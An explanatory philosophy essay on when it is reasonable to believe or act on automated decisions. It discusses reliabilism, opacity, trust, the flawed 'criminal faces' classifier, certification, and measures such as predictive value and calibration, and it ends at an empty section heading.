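# When Is It Reasonable to Trust an Automated Decision? Reliability, Explanation, Responsibility and Control

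## What does it mean to trust an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a particular case that a computer system makes by itself, or that a person makes by following the system's output. Banks use automated decisions to grant or refuse credit, hospitals use them to pick out patients who need attention, and people make small ones whenever they act on a chatbot's reply. Many of these systems now use machine learning, and often not even the engineers who built them can fully explain why a given input led to a given output. Whether it is reasonable to act on such outputs is partly a question for ethics and law and partly for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes beliefs reasonable. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beisbart (2026) starts from the fact that many people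 already base beliefs on the output of AI systems. He asks whether they are justified in doing so and, if so, where the justification comes from.

### Outputs, beliefs and decisions

The following three cases are ordinary but invented. On a hospital ward, a monitoring system estimates a 30 percent chance that a patient will get seriously worse within twelve hours and sounds an alert. The nurse comes to believe that the patient is in danger, and the doctor on duty starts treatment. At a bank, a system scores a loan applicant below the cut-off, and a refusal letter goes out the same night. A guidebook writer asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, gets the answer "1932", believes it and prints it.

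The hospital case resembles real ones. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes one involving premature babies in intensive care. Their monitors produce a continuous stream of data, which hospitals normally use for alarms and then mostly discard. When researchers fed the data into a data-analysis system under the supervision of medical experts, they found signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms had appeared.

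In each case the machine produces an output, which is a score or a statement. Someone may then form a belief from it, and someone makes a decision. In the loan case, no one at the bank has to believe anything about the applicant, because the cut-off can turn the score directly into a refusal.

It helps to distinguish the estimate from the decision based on it, because one can be wrong when the other is right. The 30 percent may be a good estimate and the treatment still a mistake, if the drug is dangerous enough. A quiet night doesn't show that the estimate was bad, since about seven in ten patients with that score should have one. The bank's score may predict default well, but someone at the bank still had to choose how much risk to accept.

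People can easily treat a system's output as a reason to believe something. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They had over 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán objects that however well the network sorts photos, facial traits alone give no reason to believe that somebody is a criminal. Making a decision about the person is a further step. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that a judge who sent someone to prison because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's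 rights.

### Written rules and learned models

Suppose somebody wrote a rule for the ward's old alarm to sound if a patient's temperature was above 38.5 degrees and their heart rate was above 110. A doctor can read this rule, ask why the threshold is 38.5, get an answer about fever and infection, and disagree with it.

In a learned model, engineers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers from past cases, so nobody writes the rule directly. In a neural network, the most common kind, the calculation runs through layers of simple units: an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. During training, the procedure compares the network's output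 for a past patient with what happened to that patient, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for many patients.

The engineers, at least, can inspect the weights that training produces, but these weights are not reasons. A reason counts for or against a conclusion in a way that a person can assess, and no single weight does that. Suppose the ward's network takes 40 measurements and has two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output. It then has 40 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 14,100 weights, and this is a tiny network. The doctor could print them all and still not know why the network gave a particular output. A weight of 0.37 between two hidden units does not stand for fever or anything else on the chart, and its effect on the output depends on the other weights and on the patient.

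Some learned models are short enough to read, such as a credit scorecard that adds up points for half a dozen facts, and a hand-written program of fifty thousand lines may be too long for anyone to follow. But large neural networks are the hardest to understand.

Müller connects this with what people want when a bank turns them down and they ask why. A full account of the calculation would be an explanation in terms of causes, and it would not satisfy them, because they are asking for a justification: whether the bank had good reasons, and whether it treated them unfairly. He does not think the machine itself has to supply this. What people are after, for now, is that the humans who use the system can explain the decisions they base on it. (Engineers have also developed methods that produce readable accounts of a model's behaviour, though how far such accounts are accurate is a matter of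 dispute.)

### Knowledge and justification

On the usual account, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has justification for it, meaning whatever makes the belief reasonable to hold. A guidebook writer who merely guesses 1932 has a true belief about the bridge but no knowledge of it. Most philosophers add a further condition, because even a well-justified belief can be true by luck. Suppose the ward's system has an excellent record, but tonight a loose electrode triggers the alert, and the patient happens to be getting worse anyway. The nurse's belief is reasonable and true, yet it would be odd to say that she knew. Beisbart notes that words like "knowledge" and "justification" carry implications about what people ought to believe, which is why he counts the subject as philosophy and not only as empirical science.

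Internalists about justification think a person's belief is justified only if she can find, on reflection, the grounds that support it. Externalists think the justification can lie in facts she knows nothing about. According to process reliabilism, the best-known externalist view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

Nurses on two wards might see identical screens, even though the alert system on Ward A is nearly always right and the one on Ward B is hardly better than a coin toss. Neither nurse has seen any results from tests of the systems, and both believe their alerts. A reliabilist will say that the nurse on Ward A is justified in believing the alerts and the nurse on Ward B is not. A strict internalist will say that their beliefs have the same justification, if any, since both nurses have the same evidence.

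Both answers have drawbacks. The reliabilist counts the belief of the nurse on Ward A as reasonable, even though she would have held it just as firmly if the hospital had bought the bad system. The internalist struggles to count some ordinary beliefs as reasonable, such as those of a small child who trusts what she sees but cannot explain why eyesight is reliable.

The literature on algorithms uses "internal" and "external" differently from traditional epistemology. Durán calls a justification internal when people justify an output by showing the steps inside the algorithm that led to it. His own view, computational reliabilism, bases justification on the system's reliability, and he counts it as external because it draws on evidence such as tests and expert practice. But a doctor who has read the test results has a reason she can cite, which should satisfy a traditional internalist, even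 though no one has looked inside the system. Whether people must see inside the system and whether they must have reasons of their own are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an answer to the other.

### Opacity

Humphreys (2009) gave the standard definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, writing about scientific simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it, meaning roughly every element that bears on whether the result is right. It is essentially opaque to her if a being of her kind could never know them all. Which elements are relevant can vary between people. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

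Opacity depends on the person as well as the process, whereas complexity is a property of the system alone. A sorting program that runs through a billion steps arguably need not be opaque to someone who has a short proof that its method always sorts correctly. Even a two-line scoring formula is opaque to an applicant who has never seen it.

That applicant's problem is secrecy, which the bank could end by publishing the formula. If he then could not understand it, his problem would be a lack of skill, and a course or a knowledgeable friend would help. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates both of these from an opacity that comes from the character and scale of machine learning. Müller similarly classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. He calls it "shallow" when the people affected do not know what the system does but the institution could find out, "standard"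 when the expert analysts do not know either, and "deep" when they could not possibly know. Publishing helps mainly with shallow opacity.

Beisbart (2021) finds Humphreys' definition of opacity too narrow. He accepts that simulations contain too many computations for anyone to check by hand, but argues that this is only part of what people mean when they call a method opaque. He proposes to define opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. Humphreys' definition may also be too easy to satisfy, since a single relevant gap in a person's knowledge is enough, which makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone. Durán and Pozzi observe that people tend to treat opacity as all or nothing, although transparency comes in degrees.

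### Is the problem new?

Humphreys was answering the philosophers of science Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, whose paper *The Philosophy of Simulation* appeared in the same 2009 volume of the journal *Synthese*. They criticised earlier work, some of it his, that claimed simulation called for a new philosophy of science. They hold that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems", and they divide the worry about a simulated result into two questions. The first is whether the computer's solution comes close enough to the true solution of the equations, which is a mathematical question. The second is whether the equations describe the real system properly, which comes up for any model, including one that a student solves with pencil and paper. They illustrate the point with a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in it. When the hinge is locked, the equation has an exact solution; when it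 is free, only a numerical calculation will do. The symbols stand for the same angle and position in both cases, so the model relates to the world in the same way.

They do grant that simulations bring one new difficulty, which is that scientists may be unable to tell whether a wrong answer came from the assumptions or the calculation. Even a right answer may be the result of two errors cancelling out, in which case it is risky to use the model on new cases.

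One of Humphreys' main complaints is that they never mention opacity. He says that before the 1940s, theoretical science could not automate the path from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to people. Now no person or group can examine every step, so an account of knowledge centred on human abilities no longer fits.

The sceptics have a strong case about the condition itself. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys' sense, and partly opaque to themselves. He traces the idea to Rousseau, who saw in 1755 that the sovereign of a nation cannot survey it as the head of an estate can, and must work through officials who add an opacity of their own. People have long acted on the results of processes they could not follow, relying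 on credentials, track records and someone to hold to account. Opacity alone therefore cannot make it unreasonable to act on an output, but it removes one way of checking the output and makes the others more important.

But the difficulty that Frigg and Reiss concede seems to get worse with learned models. A network can do well on past patients for a bad reason that nobody can see from its weights, so nobody can tell from its success alone where it will start to fail.

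### Relying and trusting

To rely on an output is to act as if it were correct. Durán and Pozzi report in their survey of the debate that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", though philosophers disagree about what that is. One sign of it is how people react when things go wrong. People are disappointed when their car will not start, but someone whose friend has given away a secret feels betrayed and can fairly demand an explanation or an apology. Trust is an attitude that people can hold towards someone who does not deserve it. Zholia Alemi's patients very likely trusted her, although she worked as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without a medical qualification.

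Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine in this sense. Mark Ryan, one of the sceptics whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, considers the view that trust involves goodwill. The person one trusts must be moved by that trust and have one's interests at heart, and it seems out of place to expect this of software. Joshua Hatherley emphasises obligation. I rely on you when I predict that you will do something and trust you when I judge that you ought to, so only something that can bear an obligation can be trusted. On a thinner account, trusting is just calculating that the other party will probably perform. A machine can meet that standard, but critics reply that this is only reliance, because it leaves no room for betrayal. Ryan concludes that people should speak of "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Joanna Bryson also worries that companies will use talk of trustworthy machines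 to shift blame from themselves to their products.

Georg Starke and colleagues reply that AI systems have a weak kind of agency, and compare them to a Berlin door key that can't be removed without locking the door, so that the key itself helps keep the house shut. But if a key has this kind of agency, it is hard to see how such agency could be enough for obligation or blame. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues reply that a doctor trusts a system when she relies on it and no longer monitors it. However, people rely on many things without monitoring them, so it is unclear why this should count as more than reliance.

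Philip Nickel's proposal looks more promising. In his view, a doctor who lets a system answer a question she used to answer herself gives it some of her authority and expects it to work as it should, but the people who built it have the duty to make sure it does. Margit Sutrop goes further, arguing that all talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi object that systems which continue to learn may behave in ways their makers could not foresee. This makes it hard to decide whom to blame, but it does not mean we can blame the system instead.

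This disagreement is partly about the word "trust", and the parties agree more than they seem to. Durán and Pozzi note that everyone who defends trust in AI also requires the system to be reliable to some degree. The refused applicant may well have a complaint against the bank, but he gains nothing by saying that the score betrayed him. He, the nurse and the guidebook writer don't have to settle whether a machine could ever deserve trust in the full sense. They still need to know whether the output is likely to be right, how much a person must know before acting on it, and who is responsible for the result.

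## Is a reliable system enough to justify belief in its outputs?

Process reliabilism goes back to Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?*. Frise (2018) illustrates the theory with perception and guesswork. According to the theory, beliefs that people form by looking at what is in front of them are justified because such beliefs are mostly true, while beliefs based on guesswork are not justified because guesses are mostly false.

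A theory like this seems well suited to opaque systems because it doesn't require anyone to follow the process. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, a paper on machine learning, people generally already take a reliabilist attitude to such systems without calling it that, which would explain why they use them so widely. But anyone deciding whether to believe an output still has to find out whether the system is reliable, and it is not obvious what should count as evidence of reliability.

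### Computational reliabilism

In 2018 Durán and the philosopher Nico Formanek applied Goldman's idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. According to their formula, which Schmidt and Blatt (2026) quote in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a person's belief in a claim related to a simulation's results is justified at a given time if, at that time, the belief results from a reliable computational process.

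The answer depends almost entirely on what "reliable" means. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a system is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Programmers verify that the software carries out the intended calculation correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which means changing the assumptions or settings slightly to see whether the result still holds. If a simulated bridge stands only when one uncertain number has exactly the value the engineers chose, they should not believe that the real bridge will stand. The third is the record of earlier implementations, both successful and unsuccessful, and the fourth is the knowledge of the experts who build and use the system.

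The record matters partly because people tend to keep using methods that work and drop the ones that fail. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested it enough to catch the critical bugs, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Programmers learned from these failures. But a good record can also mislead, as Durán shows with the Ariane 5 rocket. It broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that had worked properly on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently, and a number for its horizontal velocity grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it.

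Goldman's theory does not require the believer to have any of this evidence. Durán and Formanek do ask for it, and according to Schmidt and Blatt, they expect people to give explicit reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. So computational reliabilism was something of a hybrid from the start, because it takes from Goldman the idea that reliability justifies a belief and adds a demand that internalists would recognise.

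### Two definitions of justification

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the view to machine learning and contrasts it with the view that people should justify outputs by making the algorithm transparent. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone shows, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and she has reasons to believe the algorithm really took that path. On Durán's view, she is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. To get such a system, people must specify, code, implement and maintain it in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

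Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to pick out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Someone who favours transparency would point to the system's knowledge graph, a map of relations between drugs, genes and diseases. The graph shows that baricitinib blocks a protein called AAK1, which should make it harder for the virus to enter cells, and that it also acts on proteins involved in inflammation. A computational reliabilist would point to evidence about the system as a whole, which Durán now sorts into three types.

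Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, as well as data handling, choice of architecture and validation. BenevolentAI, for instance, uses a search method with a good record on similar problems. What Durán calls computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the system draws on established knowledge in the relevant sciences and on people who have that knowledge. BenevolentAI has theories of genetics and disease built into it. Durán uses "social construction of reliability" for the process by which a community debates, tests and finally accepts or rejects a system's results. After Richardson's team proposed baricitinib, other researchers warned that it could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The team largely agreed, research continued, and according to Durán further laboratory tests supported the original proposal.

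Durán says the first two types are necessary but not sufficient, even together. He also admits that the indicators can conflict and that he has no complete account of how to weigh them. An indicator may hold in one place and not in another. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. Durán treats Watson as only locally reliable, though he also cites reports that IBM had exaggerated what Watson could do.

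His second definition leaves out what the person knows, so the nurse on Ward A counts as fully justified, just as in Goldman's theory. Because it says "if and only if", it also implies that nobody can be justified in believing an output from an unreliable system, even after confirming it independently. Durán does not really accept this. He imagines a twin of BenevolentAI that finds a drug purely from patterns in data, with no biology built in, and allows that researchers could come to believe its result after clinical trials. The definition is therefore better read as being about people who believe an output because the system produced it.

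### The "criminal" faces

Durán's test case is Wu and Zhang's network for sorting ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The details are in Wu and Zhang (2016), *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which reprints their original paper after a reply to their critics. They had 1,856 photos of Chinese men between 18 and 55, 730 of them in the criminal set. They repeatedly trained the network on nine tenths of the photos and tested it on the rest.

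The network's best-known score is an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.954. This is the probability that the network gives a random photo from the criminal set a higher score than a random photo from the other set. Durán mistakes it for accuracy, taking it to mean that the network classified about 95 percent of faces correctly. Unlike the AUC, accuracy depends on the cut-off score above which the network labels someone a criminal. Suppose that two men from the criminal set score 0.9 and 0.8, and two from the other set score 0.7 and 0.6. The AUC is a perfect 1, because both men from the criminal set score higher than both of the others. But if the cut-off is 0.5, the network will label all four men criminals and be right about only two of them.

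The network's accuracy of 89.51 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right for about 61 percent of the photos.

Neither figure is the chance that a man is a criminal if the network says he is. Wu and Zhang make this point themselves in their reply. They put the probability that the network flags a criminal at 0.89 and the probability that it flags anyone else at 0.07, and they use China's crime rate, 0.36 percent, as the share of criminals in the population. Bayes' theorem then gives

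0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044.

Out of 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals. The network would flag about 320 of them, along with about 6,975 men who are not criminals, so fewer than one in twenty of the flagged men would be criminals. Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose any practical use of their method.

This is a difficulty for defining a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time. With these numbers, the network would classify 93 percent of the men correctly, nearly always by clearing someone innocent. A program that cleared everybody without looking at the photo would classify 99.64 percent correctly. Reliability can justify the belief that a particular man is a criminal only if it is the reliability of the accusations, not of the outputs in general.

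### What the network may have learned

Even the 4.4 percent is probably too high, since it assumes that the network would do as well on new faces as it did on Wu and Zhang's photos. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argue that there is no good reason to think it learned anything about criminals. The photos of criminals came from the police, and the others came from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources would match the labels perfectly, and a neural network will pick up such differences. Bowyer and colleagues cite Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who found that standard classifiers can often tell which dataset an image comes from.

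Bowyer and colleagues mainly discuss a different study, by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97 percent accuracy. All of its "criminal" images were scans of printed mugshots taken with the same model of camera, while all the "non-criminal" ones were photographs of live people. One of the study's authors told Bowyer and colleagues about an agreement with the journal to retract the paper.

Wu and Zhang had considered some of these problems, and in one check they assigned the labels at random and ran the experiment again. Accuracy fell to 48 percent, and they concluded that overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training photos, could not explain their original result. But the check shows very little, because when labels are random, nothing in a photo can help predict its label, and any method will be right about half the time on new photos, whether it overfits or not. Shuffling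 the labels also breaks the link between label and source, so the check could not have exposed the problem that worries Bowyer and colleagues.

Their other checks are better. They added visual noise to the photos to mask traces of particular cameras, and the network's accuracy fell to about 77 percent at the highest noise level. They also trained simpler classifiers on only the positions of facial points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and the best of these reached about 84 percent. This suggests that camera traces don't fully explain the network's accuracy and that the faces in the two sets did differ somehow.

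However, the difference may have nothing to do with crime. The curve of the upper lip was one of the features that separated the sets, and critics suggested that the network was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang reply that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, but did find typical faces from the non-criminal set somewhat more relaxed. Most of the photos in that set, they say, came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, whereas the criminal set's photos were government-issued. A man may well look more relaxed in a photo for his firm's website than in a government one. Wu and Zhang also admit that they could not control for social class, and expect that the network would have done worse if they had.

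The labels are also a problem, because 330 of the 730 "criminals" were wanted suspects. Wu and Zhang concede that it was "a serious oversight" to take court convictions at face value, and a suspect does not even have a conviction. Bowyer and colleagues doubt that any correct labels exist. They imagine five photos of one man: before he ever thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he has done it, while he is in prison, and after his release. Anyone training a classifier has to decide which of these show a criminal. To label all five that way, they would have to believe that some people are born criminals. To label only the last four that way, they would have to believe that deciding to commit a crime changes a person's face. Whether an act is a crime can also depend on the place and the year, as with smoking marijuana in the United States.

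### Can a reliabilist say what went wrong?

Goldman's theory gives the right result here. If people believed strangers were guilty whenever this network flagged them, most of those beliefs would be false, so the process would be unreliable. The beliefs would therefore be unjustified, even if nobody had noticed the problem with the photos.

But nobody could have reached that verdict from the test score alone. It also required knowing the share of criminals in the population, how Wu and Zhang collected the photos, and what the labels meant. A reliabilist needs this knowledge of what the model measures to judge an actual system. Durán is right, though, that one can expose this classifier's flaws without looking inside it, since none of this requires knowing the network's weights.

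Durán is less convincing when he uses Wu and Zhang's network to argue against transparency. He says that they appeal to the network's inner functions when they cite its AUC, and that this is circular. But AUC measures performance, and he counts performance measures among his own reliability indicators. So the case sets one kind of external evidence against another. Looking inside the network might even have helped, because an explanation that pointed to relaxed mouths would have been a reason for doubt. Durán partly concedes this in a footnote, where he notes that a supporter of post-hoc explanation could object that the network ignored the scientifically relevant aspects of the pictures.

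A strict reliabilist also cannot accept Durán's claim that the network's accuracy makes no difference. Suppose, far-fetched as it is, that researchers photographed a large random sample of 18-year-olds under identical conditions and followed them for forty years, and that nearly everyone the network had flagged went on to commit robbery. By Goldman's standard, belief in its next positive result would be justified, whether or not criminology had any theory to explain it. Durán thinks the network fails because it is cut off from the body of knowledge about crime, and he calls such approaches "just a bunch of data analysis". If a connection with established knowledge is a separate requirement, he has added something to reliabilism. It seems better to count that connection as evidence of reliability. What people know about crime and faces gives them strong reason to expect that a classifier like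 this one owes its success to some accident of the data. It would take a great deal of careful testing to outweigh that reason, though trials can do this in the case of a drug.

### Is past success enough?

Duede is more worried about relying on good test results in general. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022), he asks what entitles scientists to believe that a deep learning model is reliable. He considers several familiar answers, the most obvious being its record on data it did not see in training, which he thinks is not enough on its own. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use, and since they are opaque, scientists can't easily tell which to discard. Unusual cases are also far more common in some fields than a test set would suggest, so even a large set may miss many of them.

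People also believe instruments, and not only because of their records. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands in a lawful way as it warms, and a simulation works by following a procedure based on theory. Duede argues that deep learning fits neither of these groups, nor the model of the human expert. Scientists normally accept an expert's answer without checking it, on the presumption that she is honest and follows the best practices of her field. For both instruments and experts, he says, the comparison fails because of how scientists are related to the process behind the output. A rough explanation is that nobody derived a network's rule from a law of nature, and a network does not belong to a profession whose practices it could follow. Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that philosophers have yet to explain how.

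A reliabilist could reply that it doesn't matter whether a network resembles a thermometer or a colleague, so long as it produces truths. That is a fair point about what justification is, but it does not help scientists find out whether a network will keep producing truths, which is Duede's question. Durán would answer that reliability is a propensity, not just a track record. It concerns how the system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, and the other indicators are evidence of it, though it is hard to say which range is appropriate. This helps with BenevolentAI, which has a lot of biology built in, but for a network trained on little more than labelled examples, there may be little evidence besides test scores. Duede points out that opacity stops mattering where scientists can verify an output independently, and such checks may be their best protection.

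### Finding the source of an error

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three challenges to Durán's view. One concerns how justification passes from the indicators to a result. In the hospital case, excellent engineers may have built the ward's system, but that is a fact about the engineers, and someone has to explain how it makes tonight's alert more believable. The most natural answer is that systems built by such engineers have usually worked. If so, the indicator is only as good as that correlation, which somebody should check.

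The other challenges are that the system's reliability may depend on features inside it, and that opacity also affects errors. These seem to me more serious, or at least harder to answer from outside the system.

Schmidt and Blatt say that people need some basic information about a system's inner workings to get an idea of where its errors could come from. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, has complained that although deep learning gives the right results most of the time, when it doesn't, nobody can tell whether the fault is in the program, the method, or a change in the environment.

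In a related objection, Humphreys argues that a single error can undermine a system's reliability if it is bad enough. Suppose a face recognition system has always identified the right suspects and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The frequency of correct results has hardly changed, but Humphreys thinks people should stop calling the system reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when some reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he sets out conditions under which people should suspend or revise their assessment.

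This reply is sensible, but it partly concedes Alvarado's point. One wrong identification may be bad luck, or it may be due to a fault that will affect everybody who wears a mask. Finding out which may require looking inside the system. So although the evidence for reliability can come mostly from outside the system, the people who maintain it can't ignore its internal workings.

### The system and its user

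Schmidt and Blatt object that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the wrong thing. Goldman's theory is about processes that produce beliefs, but a computer's calculation produces an output, which a person then has to interpret. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot, developed in the German project KIARA, that helps police and other emergency workers explore dangerous buildings. Its screen might show the words "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator could easily conclude that there is certainly a door in front of the robot, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more careful. Although both see the same output, one may be forming beliefs reliably and the other not.

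Testing the software alone doesn't show how often the people using it will form true beliefs. Suppose the robot labels 90 out of 100 objects correctly. A trained operator who notices five of the ten mistakes and accepts the other labels will have 95 true beliefs about whether the labels are correct. A nervous operator who misses all ten mistakes and rejects ten correct labels will have only 80.

The robot also draws a map of radiation levels. It can detect radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain sources that are not solid, and gamma rays can mask alpha or beta rays. A police officer who does not know this could assume a blank area on the map is safe, even if the map is working as intended.

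Durán seems to accept the basic point. In his 2025 defence he says that the process includes the wider setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm, although Schmidt and Blatt complain that he does not work out what follows from this. They think it follows that a system is trustworthy only for particular groups of users. (They also think that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes.)

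Schmidt and Blatt also insist that users need reasons of their own, because nobody can step outside their own point of view to see whether a process is reliable. An officer deciding whether to enter a room needs some reason to believe the map. They propose that she rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards, because she can't assess the work of possibly hundreds of developers herself. The developers would give a certifier a "construction model" listing the system's main components and design choices, the problems they expect, and what they have done about them. The certifier could also run something like a clinical trial, and would have to examine the operators' training as well as the software.

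The officer still has to trust the certifier, but people routinely rely on experts they can't check, and it is easier to find out whether a certifier is independent and has a good reputation than to evaluate a neural network. Schmidt and Blatt add that certifiers must themselves be open to public criticism, so they expect certification to work best in liberal democracies. Their argument concerns what users need, and they do not measure how well any existing certifier provides it.

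### From belief to action

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* mainly argues that reliability can't supply moral justification, which some uses of machine learning also require. It holds that an organisation that wants to use a model in a high-stakes area must surround the model's outputs with robust human processes, which it calls a moral "wrapper".

Defenders of computational reliabilism can agree with this. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an opaque system's result, but that it is necessary and not sufficient to justify her in acting on it. She must also consider what is desirable for the patient, who might not want an operation even if the system correctly predicts that it would prolong their life. This limits what reliabilism covers but gives no reason to think it false. It also means that a company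 can't defend an automated decision just by showing that the predictions behind it are accurate.

Durán and Jongsma are less willing to compromise about transparency. To make an opaque algorithm interpretable, engineers often add a second program that describes how the first one works. Durán and Jongsma argue that people then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be opaque too, so the same problem arises again. This is a good argument against treating every readable explanation as a justification. But the second program could still be useful, because people can test it too, and by reliabilist standards a well-tested explanation could be good evidence.

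### What an ordinary user needs

Goldman's original theory could still be right about what makes a belief justified, but the nurse on Ward A can't use it to decide whether to believe her alerts. She can use a version that combines parts of Durán's view with Schmidt and Blatt's corrections. On this version, it is reasonable for a person to believe something because a system outputs it if people like her, using the system on cases like hers, usually end up with true beliefs of the kind she is forming, and if she has some reason, even a second-hand one, to think so.

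The nurse needs to know what an alert means, for instance that most patients with a 30 percent risk will not get worse that night. She should also know of any patients for whom the system is known to do badly, and she should have heard from someone with no stake in selling it that it has worked on wards like hers. She does not need to see the network's weights or understand an AUC. The hospital has to find out how the system was tested and whether its nurses read the alerts correctly, and the developers have to give enough information about the system's design for someone to trace its errors.

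If nobody at the hospital can tell a clinician who tested the system, she has little reason to believe an alert just because it sounded. She can still check the patient, and her belief will then rest on what she finds.

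## How is reliability measured, and does it carry over to the next case?

A hospital that wants to know how well an alert system works usually starts by counting its right and wrong answers. The count yields several percentages, which people easily confuse. Even the relevant percentage describes past patients, while the nurse has to decide about her current patient.

### Right and wrong alarms

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom (1 percent) have a certain illness. The system flags 90 of the 100 ill patients, so its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 90 percent. It does not flag 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, is 95 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or about 95 percent.

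As with the face classifier, the chance that an alarm is right is a separate figure from these, called the positive predictive value. The system raised 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 90 / 585, or 15.4 percent.

Now suppose the hospital moves the system to an intensive care unit where 20 percent of patients have the illness, and the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

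| Per 10,000 patients | 1% are ill | 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Alarms that are right | 15.4% | 81.8% |
| Ill patients among those with no alarm | 10 of 9,415 | 200 of 7,800 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |

An alarm is now right 81.8 percent of the time, about five times the earlier rate, although the software has not changed. Among patients who trigger no alarm, about one in 39 is ill, compared with one in 940 before. Overall accuracy has fallen slightly. A hospital therefore cannot tell from an advertised accuracy of 95 percent how often an alarm will be right there.

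### Calibration

Many systems give a probability instead of a plain alarm. Such a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain, it rains on 60 percent of those days. Let p be the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it gives, the average of y over the cases with p = v is v.

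Calibration makes forecasts easy to use. Gopalan and Hu imagine somebody who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. She should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10 percent, because at 10 percent both choices have an expected loss of 0.09. If her forecast is calibrated, she can apply this rule to it directly, even though a better forecaster might tell her more.

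A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In the hospital where 1 percent of patients are ill, a program that gave every patient a 1 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the ill ones.

Calibration also holds only on average. Suppose a system predicts a 30 percent risk of getting worse for each of 1,000 patients, and 300 of them do. If 100 of the patients had kidney disease and 60 of those got worse, compared with 240 of the other 900, the forecast for the kidney patients should have been 60 percent. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, rules this out by requiring calibration within each of many groups as well as overall.

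It is hard to measure how far a system falls short of perfect calibration. The most popular measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. If a program gives everyone a 50 percent risk and half of them fall ill, its error is zero. Suppose the output then changes to 49.9 percent for the people who will fall ill and 50.1 percent for those who won't. The change is too small to matter to a doctor, but the error jumps to about 50 percentage points, because everyone given 49.9 percent falls ill and no one given 50.1 percent does. Gopalan and Hu want a measure that doesn't jump when the output changes slightly and that has several other properties, but they report that no known measure has them all.

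### Which process is the hospital rating?

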